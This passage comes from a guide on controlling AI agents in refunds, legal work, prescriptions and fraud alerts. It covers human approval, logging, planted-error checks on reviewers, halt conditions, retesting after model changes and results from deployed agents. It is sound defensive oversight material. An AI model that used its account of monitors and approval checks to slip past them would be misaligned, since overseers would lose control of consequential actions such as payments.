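| Order of steps | Look up, state terms, get consent, pay, confirm | Check citations before the lawyer reviews | Verify identity and prescription before deciding | Gather records before recommending |
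| Human approval | Supervisor above $500 | The lawyer who signs checks every citation | Physician reviews each renewal at first | Analyst decides every alert |
| Handoff | Saved payment with a one-time key | List of unverified citations and the deadline | Medicines, allergies and reason for referral | Evidence, open questions and the deadline |
| **Carries the most weight** | Limits on actions | Human approval | Evidence | Limits on actions |

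The costly mistakes in refunds are wrong amounts and wrong recipients. Code can check both exactly, even when a request would fool the model and the supervisor.

For a court brief, neither code nor a model can reliably determine whether a real case supports the argument, so the lawyer's reading is the most important check.

If neither the agent nor the physician can see the patient's full record, both can miss the same problems in a prescription renewal, and the second approval adds little safety. A more complete record improves both decisions, so improving the evidence comes first.

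With transaction alerts, the most serious error may be closing a real case, because nobody may look at it again. The limit on closing alerts stops the agent from doing this alone, since each alert stays open until an analyst decides. The analyst can still be wrong or hurried.

### What to log

The shop should save every tool call and the versions of the prompt and code, along with the evidence, checks, approvals and policy version that an auditor would need. It should log refused requests in the same detail, because otherwise it can't tell how many honest customers its controls turn away. The log also needs protection against later changes. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they surveyed.

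The log should include the model that answered each call, which may not be the one the software requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, and the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that answered.

Reviewers need monitoring too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. To plant an error, the shop inserts a false request, such as a refund for the wrong order, and has software stop it before any money moves. If the log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would treat the agent as working without approval, even if its settings require approval.

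### When to halt

A halt should at least disable the agent's consequential actions. At the shop, code would shut off the payment tool and send open cases to the refund desk, while the agent could still answer questions about opening hours. The shop should halt at once if:

- a payment goes out twice, above the ceiling or without a required approval, because code should have made this impossible and one case means that a hard control has broken;
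- the log stops or has gaps;
- a model answers that the shop hasn't tested.

Other signs call for a slower response. If the approval queue grows or reviewers miss more planted errors, the shop can add reviewers or pause less urgent work. If the number of refusals or the total paid changes suddenly, a person should look at recent cases.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewers need the authority to stop the agent themselves, revoke its tools, and reverse pending actions. The shop should test the stop switch while payments are in progress, since some may already have left its system.

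### Why a new model or prompt needs a new test

Changing the model can increase one kind of error while reducing another. In one of Yang's comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised 4 false alarms. Part of the difference may come from how Yang collected the answers, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 gave 38 misses and 6 false alarms. With either set of Sonnet 4.6 results, a shop that switched to Sonnet 5 without testing could make more wrong payments while its customers noticed only fewer refusals.

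Behaviour can also change without an announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. A single case proves little about the cause, but it supports running some tests on a schedule as well as after known changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version and reinstating it only after a new test. An organisation that can stay on a chosen version should only need to test the new one before switching.

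When a team wants to change both the model and the prompt, *AI Assurance* (2026) advises testing the new model with the old prompt first, then changing the prompt and testing again. If both change at once, the team can't tell which one caused a new failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures after any change to the model, the prompt or the documents the agent searches.

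After such a change, the count for the rule of three starts again. The 3,000 clean trials are evidence about the old system.

### Results from deployed agents

Published results from real alert handling mainly describe speed and workload. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, reports that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The time saved doesn't measure the quality of the research, because an agent that researched alerts badly could save just as much.

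*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a more informative figure from one month of live use by three full-time analysts. The system looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The share of alerts that were not false alarms rose from 61% with the earlier rules to over 89%. A language model writes the explanations that the analysts read, so it may have contributed little to the better selection of alerts.

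Yield doesn't count the mules that never trigger an alert. If there are 100 mules in total, a system that raises 130 alerts and finds 79 mules has a yield of 61% and misses 21, while a system that raises 60 alerts and finds 54 has a yield of 90% but misses 46.

Test results are less encouraging than these deployments. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports that the best of 14 models passed only 43% of a set of money-laundering investigations. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model without access to further evidence caught 60% of the suspicious alerts, and 31% of the alerts it flagged were suspicious. Simple rules caught 78%, and 18% of the alerts they flagged were suspicious. A system that retrieved evidence and checked its own reasoning did better than either. These results favour using agents to gather evidence and write drafts while an analyst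 makes the decision.

The other fields have similar gaps. The live customer-support trial that saved staff time didn't report how often the system broke a rule, and Utah's early results don't cover renewals without a clinician's approval. The count of invented court citations can't give an error rate. Large financial firms publish figures on use, such as the 20,000 employees building agents at the bank BNY. In April 2026, US banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk, which Hsu and colleagues think has left a gap in supervisory expectations.

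A bank could fill much of the gap by having a second analyst reassess a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's recommendation. If the analyst found no mistakes in 300 alerts, the rate of wrongly closed alerts would probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to 100 in every 10,000.
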